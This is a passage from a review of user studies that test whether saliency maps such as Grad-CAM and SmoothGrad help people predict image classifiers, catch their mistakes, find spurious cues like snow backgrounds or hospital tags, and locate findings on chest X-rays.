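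Samuel and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's broad highlights helped people and that fine detail may have hindered them. They add that a network may tell animals apart by texture, colour or even background, so the map for the true class needn't outline the animal. The question is also a problem because people could do well by spotting the class the network predicted, even if they had no idea whether that prediction was right. The network was right on 96.6% of the images in its dataset, so the true class was probably its prediction in most trials.

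In *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021) had about 3,200 crowd workers play a guessing game instead of looking at saliency maps. The workers first saw only the 5% of pixels in a photograph of food or an animal that a saliency method had ranked highest for a ResNet-50. If they couldn't pick the right label from a list, the software revealed more pixels. The score is the area under a curve of correct answers against the share of pixels revealed, so a higher score means that people recognised the object from fewer pixels.

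The researchers also ran a deletion test without retraining and measured the network's accuracy, so a lower score is better on that test.

| Method | People, food | People, animals | Deletion, food | Deletion, animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.752 | 0.159 | 0.115 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.696 | 0.060 | 0.048 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.592 | 0.072 | 0.054 |
| Gradient map | 0.396 | 0.608 | 0.087 | 0.059 |
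| Random pixels | 0.334 | 0.354 | 0.140 | 0.137 |

Grad-CAM worked best for people on both sets of images, but on the food images it did worse than random pixels in the deletion test. The shape of the highlighted area probably explains much of this difference. Grad-CAM reveals a connected patch that people can recognise, such as a cat's face, while the other methods reveal scattered specks. Deleting specks damages much of the photograph and quickly lowers the network's accuracy, whereas deleting one patch leaves the rest intact.

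The game also doesn't test whether a method depends on the model. Guided Backpropagation came second with people, although its maps of ordinary photographs barely change when the network's weights are reset. Lu and colleagues treat the workers' results as the ground truth for judging automatic tests, which is reasonable if the goal is to find the pixels from which people can recognise an object. But they point out that a network might recognise an aeroplane by the sky around it. A faithful map of that network would do badly in the game.

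### Guessing the object behind a map

In 2026, Bilgiç and colleagues ran a similar test on models that compare images with text. They used 50 photographs, each with at least two objects, and five methods: Grad-CAM, LeGrad, CheferCAM, AttentionCAM and DAAM. They did not test SmoothGrad. For every photograph and method, they made maps for two objects in the picture and one that was absent, with and without their correction for overlap between text embeddings.

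Two hundred people from 21 countries each saw 30 of these maps, plus one easy map to check that they were paying attention. Without knowing the text behind each map, they chose between the two objects and "none of them", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After learning the answer, they rated how well the map had helped them understand it. The correction raised accuracy, confidence and the final rating.

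The user study probably overstates how well the correction works. The correction removed the overlap between the object's name and the names of the other objects in the trial, which were the alternatives people had to tell apart. Outside an experiment, nobody may know which alternatives to remove. The scoring is also debatable for absent objects. A person who looks at a "cat" map and answers "dog" may have correctly read what raised the model's score, but the study counts the answer as wrong.

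People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The study's test statistics imply that the choice of method accounted for about 15% of the variation in accuracy (setting aside the effect of the correction) but only about 4% in confidence. Some methods misled people much more often than others, but people were only slightly less confident with those methods. The choice of method accounted for about 13% of the variation in the final rating, which is unsurprising because people had just learned whether the map had misled them.

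### Believing wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people notice a network's mistakes. It comprised 19 studies with 50 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each, 950 people in all. On average, the workers rated their experience of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. The studies covered four methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of an image with patches from the training images.

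The researchers used ImageNet and photographs of 200 bird species. They chose birds because few people can tell so many species apart. They hid the names of the predicted classes on both datasets because someone who saw a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" could reject the prediction without looking at the explanation.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. Across all methods and both datasets, they found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. With Grad-CAM on birds, they believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, the highest rate of belief in wrong predictions for any method on either dataset. With Grad-CAM on ImageNet, they believed 70.8% of the right predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones.

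The fact that people believe most right predictions therefore doesn't show that they judge them well. Suppose a bird classifier is right 80% of the time. By these rates, a prediction that a person believes has an 81% chance of being right, and one that a person doubts has a 23% chance of being wrong, up from 20%. On ImageNet, belief would raise the chance that a prediction is right to 84%.

Kim and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, a term that usually means reading new evidence as support for an existing belief. They conclude that people given an explanation tend to believe the prediction, even when it is wrong. The result shows that people believed too many wrong predictions, but it can't show that the maps caused this. Participants may have assumed from the start that the network was usually right, or preferred to agree. On ImageNet, given how much participants varied, 55.2%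 is also too close to 50% to establish that Grad-CAM users leaned towards believing wrong predictions at all.

A group that saw predictions without explanations would help separate these causes. Kim and colleagues did not include one because, with the class names hidden, its members would have had no relevant information. Their answers therefore couldn't show how well people can judge a prediction, but would still show how often people say yes by default.

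Shen and Huang (2020) asked people to pick out wrongly predicted labels, either with or without explanations, so any difference between the groups could come from the explanations. A drawback of showing labels is that people can draw on what they already know about the objects. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) also asked people to decide whether a prediction was right after seeing an explanation. They found that automatic scores for saliency maps were a poor guide to how well people did the task with the maps.

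Kim and colleagues found the same for Grad-CAM. They scored its maps with three measures of how well a highlight matches the object, including IoU and the pointing game, and the scores had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the predictions. People may be able to judge whether a highlight fits an object, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' study, but a good fit didn't reliably make them believe a prediction when they couldn't see its label.

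### One photograph, four maps

The main task in HIVE makes it harder to agree with everything. Participants saw one photograph with four explanations, each for a different class, and had to pick the correct class. For the two heatmap methods, they also had to say which class they thought the network had predicted. Guessing would give 25% on either question. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

| Question | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
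|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which class is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Which class did the network predict? | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the network was wrong about a bird, people found the correct class from the maps only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They identified the network's own answer in 53.6% of these cases, more than twice as often as by guessing. When the network was right, its answer was also the correct class, and people found it about 70% of the time. That result isn't good evidence on its own that they could recognise the correct class, because they may have been identifying the network's answer.

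The Grad-CAM maps therefore helped people identify which species the network predicted, but gave them almost no information about whether the prediction was correct. People probably scored 71.2% mostly by spotting the network's prediction, which happened to be correct. A person who could recognise the species from the highlighted features would have done well in both cases.

Even a faithful map may not help a reader judge whether a prediction is right. If a network mistakes one sparrow for another because of its wing pattern, a faithful map for the predicted species will highlight the wing. The reader can see where the evidence is, but someone who doesn't know the two species can't judge whether the wing supports the prediction. A bird expert might be able to, and Kim and colleagues say an ideal study would include such experts.

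Participants sometimes doubted the class the network seemed to predict and gave different answers to the two questions. If they had always picked that class as the correct one, and spread their remaining choices evenly, they would have found the correct species in only about 15% of the cases the network got wrong. When they doubted the prediction, however, they found the right species no more often than they would have by guessing.

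The maps would also be a poor basis for overruling the network. If the bird classifier is right 80% of the time, people choosing among the four Grad-CAM maps would find the correct species about 62% of the time, so they would do better to accept every prediction.

The pattern is weaker on ImageNet, where people identified the network's wrong answers only 35.6% of the time. There the maps were less informative about both the network's choice and the correct class. Telling participants the photograph's true class didn't help. With Grad-CAM, they picked the correct map slightly less often, falling from 51.2% to 49.2% when the network was right and from 30.0% to 27.2% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred maps that outlined the named object well because they knew the class name.

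People found it hard to identify the network's prediction even when the heatmaps fully determined it. BagNet adds up the values in each class's heatmap and predicts the class with the highest total, so participants only had to pick out the strongest of four heatmaps by eye. On birds, they chose correctly 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The four heatmaps may have looked too similar, since all came from the network's leading classes or the true class.

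These results come from small groups of people whose scores varied widely. With 50 participants, the score of 71.2% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the scores of 26.4% and 53.6% have standard errors of about 3 and 4. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference between the last two, but that difference comes from one bird classifier and from workers who spent about seven minutes on the study.

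### What ratings measure

In many studies, people give their opinion of a map but aren't tested on what they learned from it. Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, had people rate how reliable AlexNet and VGG-16 seemed. More recently, Bhusal and colleagues ran a user study to find out whether people preferred the steadier maps of adversarially trained networks.

Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision took part in the study. Each student saw plain gradient maps, not SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, for 20 images from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they saw maps from an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and one with both adversarial training and smoothing. They rated two statements from 1 to 5: that the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision, and that they trusted the classification because of the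 explanation.

| Training | Sufficiency | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 |

When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the map from the network with smoothing as the easiest to understand, 27% chose the one from the network with adversarial training alone, and 15% chose the one from the ordinary network. Some said the smoothed network's maps matched the object better and the ordinary network's maps were too noisy.

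The students' trust rose although adversarial training had about doubled the networks' mistakes on ordinary images. The networks' better resistance to altered images may still have justified the trust, but the students could not tell either fact from a gradient map. They were judging how the maps looked, and the adversarially trained networks produced neater maps.

An average rating also can't show whether people trust correct predictions more than wrong ones. Suppose a network is correct on half of a set of images. One group rates every correct prediction 5 and every wrong one 1, while another group rates every prediction 3. Both groups have an average trust of 3, but only the first can tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Researchers therefore need to compare the ratings for correct and wrong predictions. In HIVE's agreement task on birds, Grad-CAM users had an average confidence of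 2.9 for correct predictions and 2.8 for wrong ones.

Ratings of sufficiency have a related weakness, because people can feel that they understand a decision when they have the wrong explanation for it. A student who sees a highlight on a dog's face may conclude that the network recognised the face and give the map a 5, even if the network responded to the collar. Only a question with a checkable answer, such as whether the prediction would change without the collar, can reveal the mistake. The ratings Bhusal and colleagues collected are good evidence that people prefer the maps of adversarially trained networks, but they don't test whether anyone understood those networks better.

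Samuel and colleagues collected both ratings and test answers, and the two ranked the methods differently. In one survey, people rated whether the maps for several photographs of the same bird species focused on similar parts of the bird. FullGrad scored 4.51 out of 5, SmoothGrad 3.80 and Grad-CAM 3.22, the lowest of the nine methods. In the matching test, Grad-CAM came first and FullGrad was close to chance. These results don't contradict each other, because the surveys used different images and asked about different qualities. A method that always outlines the whole bird would look consistent but give people little help in telling one class from another. Still, the ratings were a poor guide to which method would work best in the matching test.

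In another survey, people saw maps for wrongly classified images and rated how well the maps justified the mistake, a quality Samuel and colleagues call reliability. Grad-CAM scored 3.22 and SmoothGrad 3.18, both only slightly above the neutral 3, and all nine methods scored between 3.11 and 3.38. A high rating could mean either that the map revealed why the network went wrong or that it made a wrong answer look reasonable.

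HIVE's participants overrated their understanding until they saw their scores. Across the methods, their average rating was 3.7 out of 5 after reading the description of the method, 3.8 after the task and 3.5 after learning their score. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better. The drop is small, but it suggests that doing the task without feedback didn't show people how little they had understood.

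Participants still valued the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a network without explanations would have to be for people to choose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2% for medium-risk uses such as automatic grocery checkout, and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as autonomous driving. People may want explanations for good reasons that these tasks didn't measure, such as being able to examine a decision after an accident. But if they want explanations to help them catch the network's errors, they would be giving up accuracy for help that the explanations in HIVE mostly failed to provide.

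## Can people predict a model or find its faults from the maps?

Someone who understands how a classifier works should be able to predict its answer for a new photograph. Researchers call how well a person can do this simulatability. It has an advantage over ratings of trust or clarity, because each prediction is either right or wrong.

A fair test has to hide the saliency maps while people predict the network's answers, because the maps can give those answers away. Suppose a method coloured the left half of the picture whenever the network answered "wolf" and the right half whenever it answered "husky". People would soon predict every answer without learning anything about how the network tells the animals apart. Real maps can reveal the answer too. In HIVE, people could often pick out the network's choice of bird from four maps. Also, a map exists only after the network has processed the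 image, so anyone who has the map could look up the answer. The better design shows people maps for some images and then asks about new images without maps. In two 2026 user studies with other aims, Bilgiç and colleagues kept the maps in view, and Bhusal and colleagues collected ratings.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, hid the maps in this way and tested six saliency methods, including SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. They recruited 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed all three screening steps: a practice task, a quiz on the instructions and attention checks.

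Each person went through three rounds. In each round they studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new images shown without maps. During the test they could look back at that round's five examples.

Each of the three tasks had eight groups of about 30 people. During training, six groups each saw maps from one of the methods, and a seventh saw only the images and predictions. The eighth saw maps of what stands out to the human eye, which don't depend on the classifier. This group controlled for the possibility that any coloured overlay makes people look harder at the images.

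The researchers scored each method by its utility:

utility = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

The utility score combines the ratios from the three rounds into one number. On the wolf and husky task, for example, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps were right 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for people who had seen no maps, which gives a utility of 1.34. In the table, a dagger marks a score significantly better than no maps.

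| Maps shown in training | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34† | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22† | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20† | 1.13† | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11† | 0.98 |
| Gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13† | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The wolf and husky classifier was a GoogLeNet that the researchers had deliberately trained on biased photographs, so it relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass. Half of the predictions people saw were wrong, so someone who just named the animal would score 50%. Out of 21 test questions, people got about 17 right after studying Grad-CAM maps, 15 or 16 after studying SmoothGrad maps and 13 without maps. With Grad-CAM, people already got 77.6% right after only five examples. The evidence for SmoothGrad is weaker because its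 result only just reached significance (p = 0.034).

The leaf classifier separated two plant families that the researchers had chosen because they are hard to tell apart by shape, so people had to notice details such as veins and leaf edges. They were right 75% of the time without maps, 85% after seeing SmoothGrad maps and 83% after seeing Grad-CAM maps. Only SmoothGrad's improvement was statistically significant, but the two methods differed by less than three percentage points, so the result isn't evidence that SmoothGrad works better than Grad-CAM on leaves.

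For the last task, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused. Again, half of the predictions were wrong. People averaged 60% without maps, 56% after SmoothGrad maps and 54% after Grad-CAM maps, and none of the methods made a significant difference. Each average would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points even if every answer were independent. The study could have missed a small benefit, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as the benefit for wolves and huskies.

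The group without maps didn't improve with practice either, scoring 58.8%, 62.2% and 58.8% in the three rounds. The network's confusion between the foxes may not follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 examples. If so, no other kind of explanation would have helped people in this test.

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method overall because it was the only one that was significantly better than no maps on two tasks. That conclusion depends heavily on the significance threshold. Grad-CAM's gain on the wolf and husky task was about as large as SmoothGrad's gains on that task and the leaf task combined.

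The plain gradient map barely helped people predict the model on wolves and huskies but tied for first place on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps help more when their level of detail matches the features, such as a coarse map for a background or a fine one for leaf veins. A gradient map breaks a large patch of snow into specks, which people may mistake for many small features. This explanation seems plausible. They also suggest that people took longer to learn from Grad-CAM's coarse maps of leaves, but their own data are evidence against this. Grad-CAM users scored 81.9% in the first round, close to the best group's 83.2%, and finished sooner than users of any other method.

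### Knowing where but not what

Colin and colleagues attribute the failure on foxes to saliency maps showing where the evidence is but not what it is. If the maps for both foxes highlight the ears, the network might be responding to their length, their colour, their width at the base or the fur inside them. Someone who knows only that the ears matter can't predict the answer for a new fox, because every fox has ears. People learn much more from a highlight on the background of a picture of a husky in the snow, because that background contains little except snow, which other pictures in the set don't have.

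If this account is right, maps should help least when the highlighted parts of the two classes look alike. To test this, the researchers cut out patches around the most important points on the maps and compared the patches of one class with those of the other. They measured similarity with LPIPS, a score computed from neural-network features that approximates human judgements. For Grad-CAM, the similarity was 0.241 for wolves and huskies, 0.312 for leaves and 0.380 for foxes, and its utility fell in the same order. For SmoothGrad, the similarity was 0.285, 0.286 and 0.384 respectively. Across all 18 combinations of method and task, the correlation between similarity and utility, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.75.

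The 18 combinations come from only three pairs of classes, though, and those pairs differ in many other ways. The researchers also suggest that maps might stop being useful above a certain level of similarity, but one of their own results doesn't fit this. Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411 on the leaves, slightly higher than any method on the foxes, yet it helped people significantly. The where-and-what argument is logically convincing, but the experiment supports it only modestly.

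The researchers also considered whether the maps that failed did so because they were unfaithful. They ran deletion tests and found a weak and perhaps negative relation between the deletion scores and utility. Some of the methods that helped people least had some of the best deletion scores. Two other automatic tests of faithfulness predicted utility no better.

This could mean that faithfulness matters little to users, or that deletion tests measure it badly. The tests have known faults and tend to favour the scattered specks that people find hard to read, as Lu and colleagues' guessing game showed. Grad-CAM allows a cleaner comparison because both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 end in average pooling, so averaging the gradients loses nothing in either network. Yet Grad-CAM helped with the wolves and huskies but not with the foxes, so averaging errors can't explain the failure.

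The researchers also considered whether some maps were too complicated to take in. They estimated complexity by how well each map compressed as a JPEG file. For wolves and huskies, the simplest maps were the most useful. The pattern was unclear for leaves, and the fox maps were no more complicated than the others.

One of the researchers continued this work in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024). He concludes that saliency maps are enough to find biases in simple settings but not in complex ones. He turns to methods that extract the visual concepts a network uses and estimate each one's importance. He also tries to train networks whose reasoning is closer to a person's, so that a highlight on the ears would more often mean what people expect.

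### Predicting answers to questions about pictures

An earlier test gave people much more practice. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, used a network that answers written questions about images, a task called visual question answering (VQA). Each of 280 Mechanical Turk workers saw one question, such as "What time is it?", with 100 different images. The first 50 were for practice and the rest for testing. Some workers predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted its answer.

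Telling workers after each training image whether they had been right raised their accuracy from 62.7% to about 75.8% at predicting whether the network would answer correctly, and from 21.3% to 51.1% at predicting the answer itself. Always choosing the network's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.4%, so workers had learned more than its most common answers.

Adding Grad-CAM maps made no statistically significant difference to either task, and neither did adding the network's own attention maps or bars showing its confidence. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried showing the explanations throughout, only during training, and only during the test to people who had received no feedback. The training-only version is the closest to Colin and colleagues' design. The workers were spread across many conditions, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

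Many patterns in this network's answers had little to do with location in the image. It tended to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time. Workers could learn these patterns from the answers alone, and a heatmap could not have made them clearer.

The maps did contain some information about failures. A small program trained on features of the question and the image predicted failures with 65% accuracy, which rose to 73.1% when the researchers replaced the image features with Grad-CAM maps. But the program learned from two-thirds of a large dataset, far more than the 50 examples each worker had. People may also see patterns in the maps that aren't there. The researchers found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations when they tried the task themselves.

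*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) reported a similar result for attention maps, which it does not describe as Grad-CAM. People judged whether a visual question answering (VQA) network would answer correctly, and they were right 57.2% of the time without maps and 56.9% with them. A particular difficulty was that the network could attend to the relevant part of an image and still answer wrongly. Adding a second map, which showed regions likely to cause errors, helped most in those cases.

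A third experiment found a small benefit from saliency maps, though it used neither SmoothGrad nor Grad-CAM. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. Sixty-four people predicted whether a VGG-16 network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph they could study 12 similar examples, and half of the people saw maps for those examples. The people who saw maps were right 60.7% of the time and the others 55.1%, a difference of less than one question out of 14.

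The maps changed what people noticed more than how well they predicted the network's output. When people saw maps, 84% of the features they mentioned had a location on or near the animal, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% when they didn't. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps draw attention away from contrast, lighting and other properties of the whole picture, which a map can't highlight. When the network missed an animal, the map was also nearly blank, so it showed that the network had found little evidence but not what would have led it to detect the animal.

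Leavitt and Morcos cite the studies by Chandrasekaran and Alqaraawi as reasons to doubt that saliency maps work, and suggest that people may not benefit because the maps look meaningful but are unrelated to the model. A control group in a later study by Colin and colleagues makes this unlikely as a general explanation. On images of wolves and huskies, control maps unrelated to the model had a utility of 0.95, compared with 1.34 for Grad-CAM, so the people who saw Grad-CAM maps must have learned something about the classifier from them.

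### Judging whether a model is ready to sell

Developers often want to know whether a model has a fault that should stop them from using it, rather than predict its individual answers. In the user study in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, played testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and with gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients maps. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The study didn't include Grad-CAM.

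The model was a ResNet-50 that classified ten dog breeds. One version was normal, another had random weights in its top layer, and a third was trained on random labels. A fourth was trained on images that placed each breed on its own background, such as beagles in a canyon and pugs on a highway, so the network could use the scenery instead of the dog. In the fifth condition, the normal model classified breeds that were not in its training data.

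People rejected the models with random weights or random labels, and the model tested on unfamiliar breeds, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They rarely gave the maps as their reason. This was sensible because a label is easier to check than a heatmap. The researchers acknowledge that people might depend less on labels in a field they don't know.

The model that relied on backgrounds is a better test of the maps, because its labels would mostly have been right on photographs with the same backgrounds. People who saw SmoothGrad maps rated it 1.98 on average, compared with 3.77 for the normal model. With plain gradient maps, the averages were 2.35 and 3.88. With Integrated Gradients, they were 3.05 and 2.81, so those users rated the faulty model slightly higher. For each kind of map, most people said the faulty model's maps did not highlight what they expected.

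The researchers conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the maps. This seems too harsh for SmoothGrad, whose users clearly preferred the normal model to the one that relied on backgrounds. They were less decisive than with wrong labels, though, and some still recommended the faulty model. The study also had no group without maps, so people might have become suspicious just from seeing every pug on a highway.

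Separate measurements on a smaller network that distinguished birds from dogs confirm that the maps contained the information. The researchers put all the birds against a sky and all the dogs in a bamboo forest. The SmoothGrad maps had a structural similarity of 0.63 with a mask covering only the background, while unrelated noise scored almost zero. The similarity rose to 0.83 when they weighted the mask by the map of the background alone.

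The same maps were little use for finding mislabelled training images. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the birds and dogs, trained a network, and compared its maps of the mislabelled images with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This isn't surprising, because a wrong label doesn't change the photograph, and a network that classifies a dog as a bird may still be responding to the dog.

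### Faults that nobody has pointed out

In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers could compare the maps with a fault they already knew about, but a developer usually doesn't know where the fault is. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, but nobody has told her about the tag.

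They built such networks by adding a signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background, and the images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dogs. To check that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the signal's class. They called the network spurious if more than 85% switched. To count as normal, a network had to stay below 10% for every signal and class.

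They compared SmoothGrad, gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation in three situations:

- **The developer knows the signal.** A good map of an image with a tag should highlight the tag if the network relies on it. The methods could do this for tags and stripes, but were less effective for a blurred background.
- **The developer doesn't know the signal and looks at ordinary images.** The maps of the spurious network would have to differ visibly from those of the normal one. None of the methods revealed the problem conclusively.
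- **The network is normal, but the image contains the signal.** The map should not suggest that the network relies on the signal. The methods were prone to this false alarm.

The failure on ordinary images happens because even a faithful method can't highlight a tag that isn't in the X-ray. The false alarms may come partly from gradient maps responding to edges, because a printed tag has many edges.

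The researchers then had 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. A control group saw only the predictions. Other groups saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes. The researchers warned only half of the participants about possible spurious signals.

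Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people detect the fault. With the warning, only TCAV helped, and only for visible signals. SmoothGrad therefore did not help even when people knew what kind of fault to look for. TCAV also had an advantage in this test, because using it requires someone to have already thought of testing for stripes, and a developer may not have.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more hopeful position. Its subtitle claims that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and it proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on that task. Both positions can be right if explanations contain traces of a fault that people overlook. The VQA program's use of Grad-CAM maps suggests this can happen. In that case, browsing the heatmaps would not be enough, and a developer would also need software to search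 them.

### Why the snow was easier to find

Colin and colleagues' participants learned how the wolf and husky classifier behaved, but the people in the 2022 study missed similar faults. One difference is whether people can see the fault in the highlighted area. The wolf and husky classifier relied on snow, which is easy to recognize. But a map highlights a blurred background the same way it highlights a sharp one, so people may conclude that the network uses the scenery when it uses the blur. Similarly, a map that highlights the ears of two similar foxes doesn't show which feature of the ears the network uses to tell them apart.

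Finding a fault from the maps also depends on whether the fault has a location and appears in the images that people examine. Every photograph of a wolf or husky had a background, so every map could provide a clue. A hospital tag may appear in only a small share of X-rays, and a network's habit of answering "no" has no location for a map to highlight.

Prior suspicion doesn't fully explain why maps helped people in one study and not the other. Nobody told the wolf and husky participants to watch the background, yet most of them seem to have learned the rule. In the 2022 study, warning people didn't make SmoothGrad effective. The tasks may explain part of the difference. Colin and colleagues trained people to infer rules from maps and showed them many wrong predictions. When the network labels a husky in the snow as a wolf and the map highlights the snow, the rule is almost obvious. People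 in the 2022 study had to decide whether to recommend a model, which also depends on how serious they think a fault is, so someone could notice the stripes and still recommend the model.

People can also find the rule a model uses without recognising it as a fault. The wolf and husky participants only had to predict the classifier's answers, not judge whether it was safe to use. Most people know that snow doesn't make a dog a wolf, but a highlighted area in an X-ray may be a valid sign of disease that only a specialist would recognise.

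Adebayo and colleagues advise developers who suspect a visible signal to make maps of images that contain it, for the associated class. These maps alone can cause a false alarm, so the developer should also change the images. Pasting the tag onto X-rays without one and counting how many predictions switch tests the suspicion directly, without a saliency map. In a similarly simple check for the birds and dogs, the researchers showed the network the skies and bamboo forests without any animals, and it still gave the associated label 97% of the time.

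Once someone suspects a particular fault, a heatmap is often not the best test for it. A map would be most valuable for suggesting a fault that nobody had thought of. The wolf and husky experiment shows that this can work for a large, visible feature that appears in every picture, but the evidence so far is mostly negative for subtle or rare faults.

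## Do the maps improve clinicians' decisions?

Radiologists have expertise that crowd workers lacked when they looked at heatmaps of unfamiliar birds. They can often tell whether a highlighted patch of lung looks diseased, and their mistakes could harm patients. Specialists can also mark the lesions on a scan, so researchers can compare a map with those marks.

A map can mark the right place without helping clinicians reach a better diagnosis, and researchers sometimes check only the location. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* (2026) reviews models that detect a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Most of the models included explanations, usually Grad-CAM or CAM maps, but no study had tested whether these changed diagnostic accuracy or clinical decisions.

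### Grad-CAM against radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared radiologists with seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients but not SmoothGrad. The networks had learned from labels alone, without outlines, to detect ten findings, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and tubes or other support devices.

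Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others drew a second set as a human benchmark that allowed for disagreement between experts. The researchers scored the maps and these three radiologists on overlap and hit rate. Overlap was the average IoU with the reference outline. Hit rate was the score in the pointing game, using the map's brightest point or the point that a radiologist chose as most representative.

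Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination. In the July 2022 version of the preprint, its overlap was on average 26.6% worse than the radiologists' (95% interval 18.1% to 35.0%), and its hit rate was 29.4% worse (15.0% to 43.2%). These differences are relative, so if the radiologists' overlap were 0.50, an overlap 26.6% worse would be 0.37.

The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists varied widely by finding. It was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 65.9% worse. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1% better. Its overlap was also better for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Radiologists use some discretion in deciding where a finding ends, which may explain why a broad highlight did well on these two. Grad-CAM's hit rate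 was not significantly better than the radiologists' for any finding.

Grad-CAM was least accurate at locating small lesions and those with long or irregular shapes. When an X-ray showed several separate lesions, Grad-CAM often covered them with one large highlight, and the gap in hit rate between the map and the radiologists widened. Saporta and colleagues suspect that the map's coarse grid is the cause. They describe a 14-by-14 map enlarged to about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so each value covers a square about 143 pixels wide, which can contain a whole small nodule.

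These figures overstate how well Grad-CAM would perform in everyday use. They cover only X-rays on which the networks had correctly detected the finding, and they come from an ensemble of 30 networks. For all ten findings, the best single network had a lower overlap than the ensemble. The radiologists also had an advantage, because the researchers told them which findings were present before they drew anything.

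The maps located findings more accurately when the network was more confident, and Saporta and colleagues suggest that they may be safer to use with confident positive predictions. But the rank correlation between confidence and overlap was only 0.285 across all findings, so confidence is a weak guide to whether a particular map highlights the right place.

### Is the map wrong, or the model?

The networks were very good at recognising support devices, scoring an X-ray with a device higher than one without about 97% of the time. But the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases, compared with over 90% for the radiologists' points.

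One possible reason is that the network did not rely on the device. If it used a portable machine's marker instead, as some covid-19 models did, a faithful map would highlight the marker and miss the tube. Alternatively, the network may have recognised the tube correctly while the map highlighted the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues call this the "nightmare scenario", because a bad map could lead a hospital to reject a sound model. The model and the map could also both be flawed. The localization score is equally poor in all three cases.

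The map's coarse grid may explain why the brightest point misses the tube. A tube may be much narrower than one of the grid's squares, so the brightest point can land beside the tube even when it is in the correct square. Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients is a less likely cause, because DenseNet-121 ends in average pooling.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by erasing the tube from the image and checking whether the prediction changes. Saporta and colleagues conclude that, without such a test, people should not use saliency maps to judge whether a model relies on the right part of an image. Retraining the network can also change the map for the same X-ray, so a misplaced highlight may not recur in another model of the same design.

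### When the model is biased

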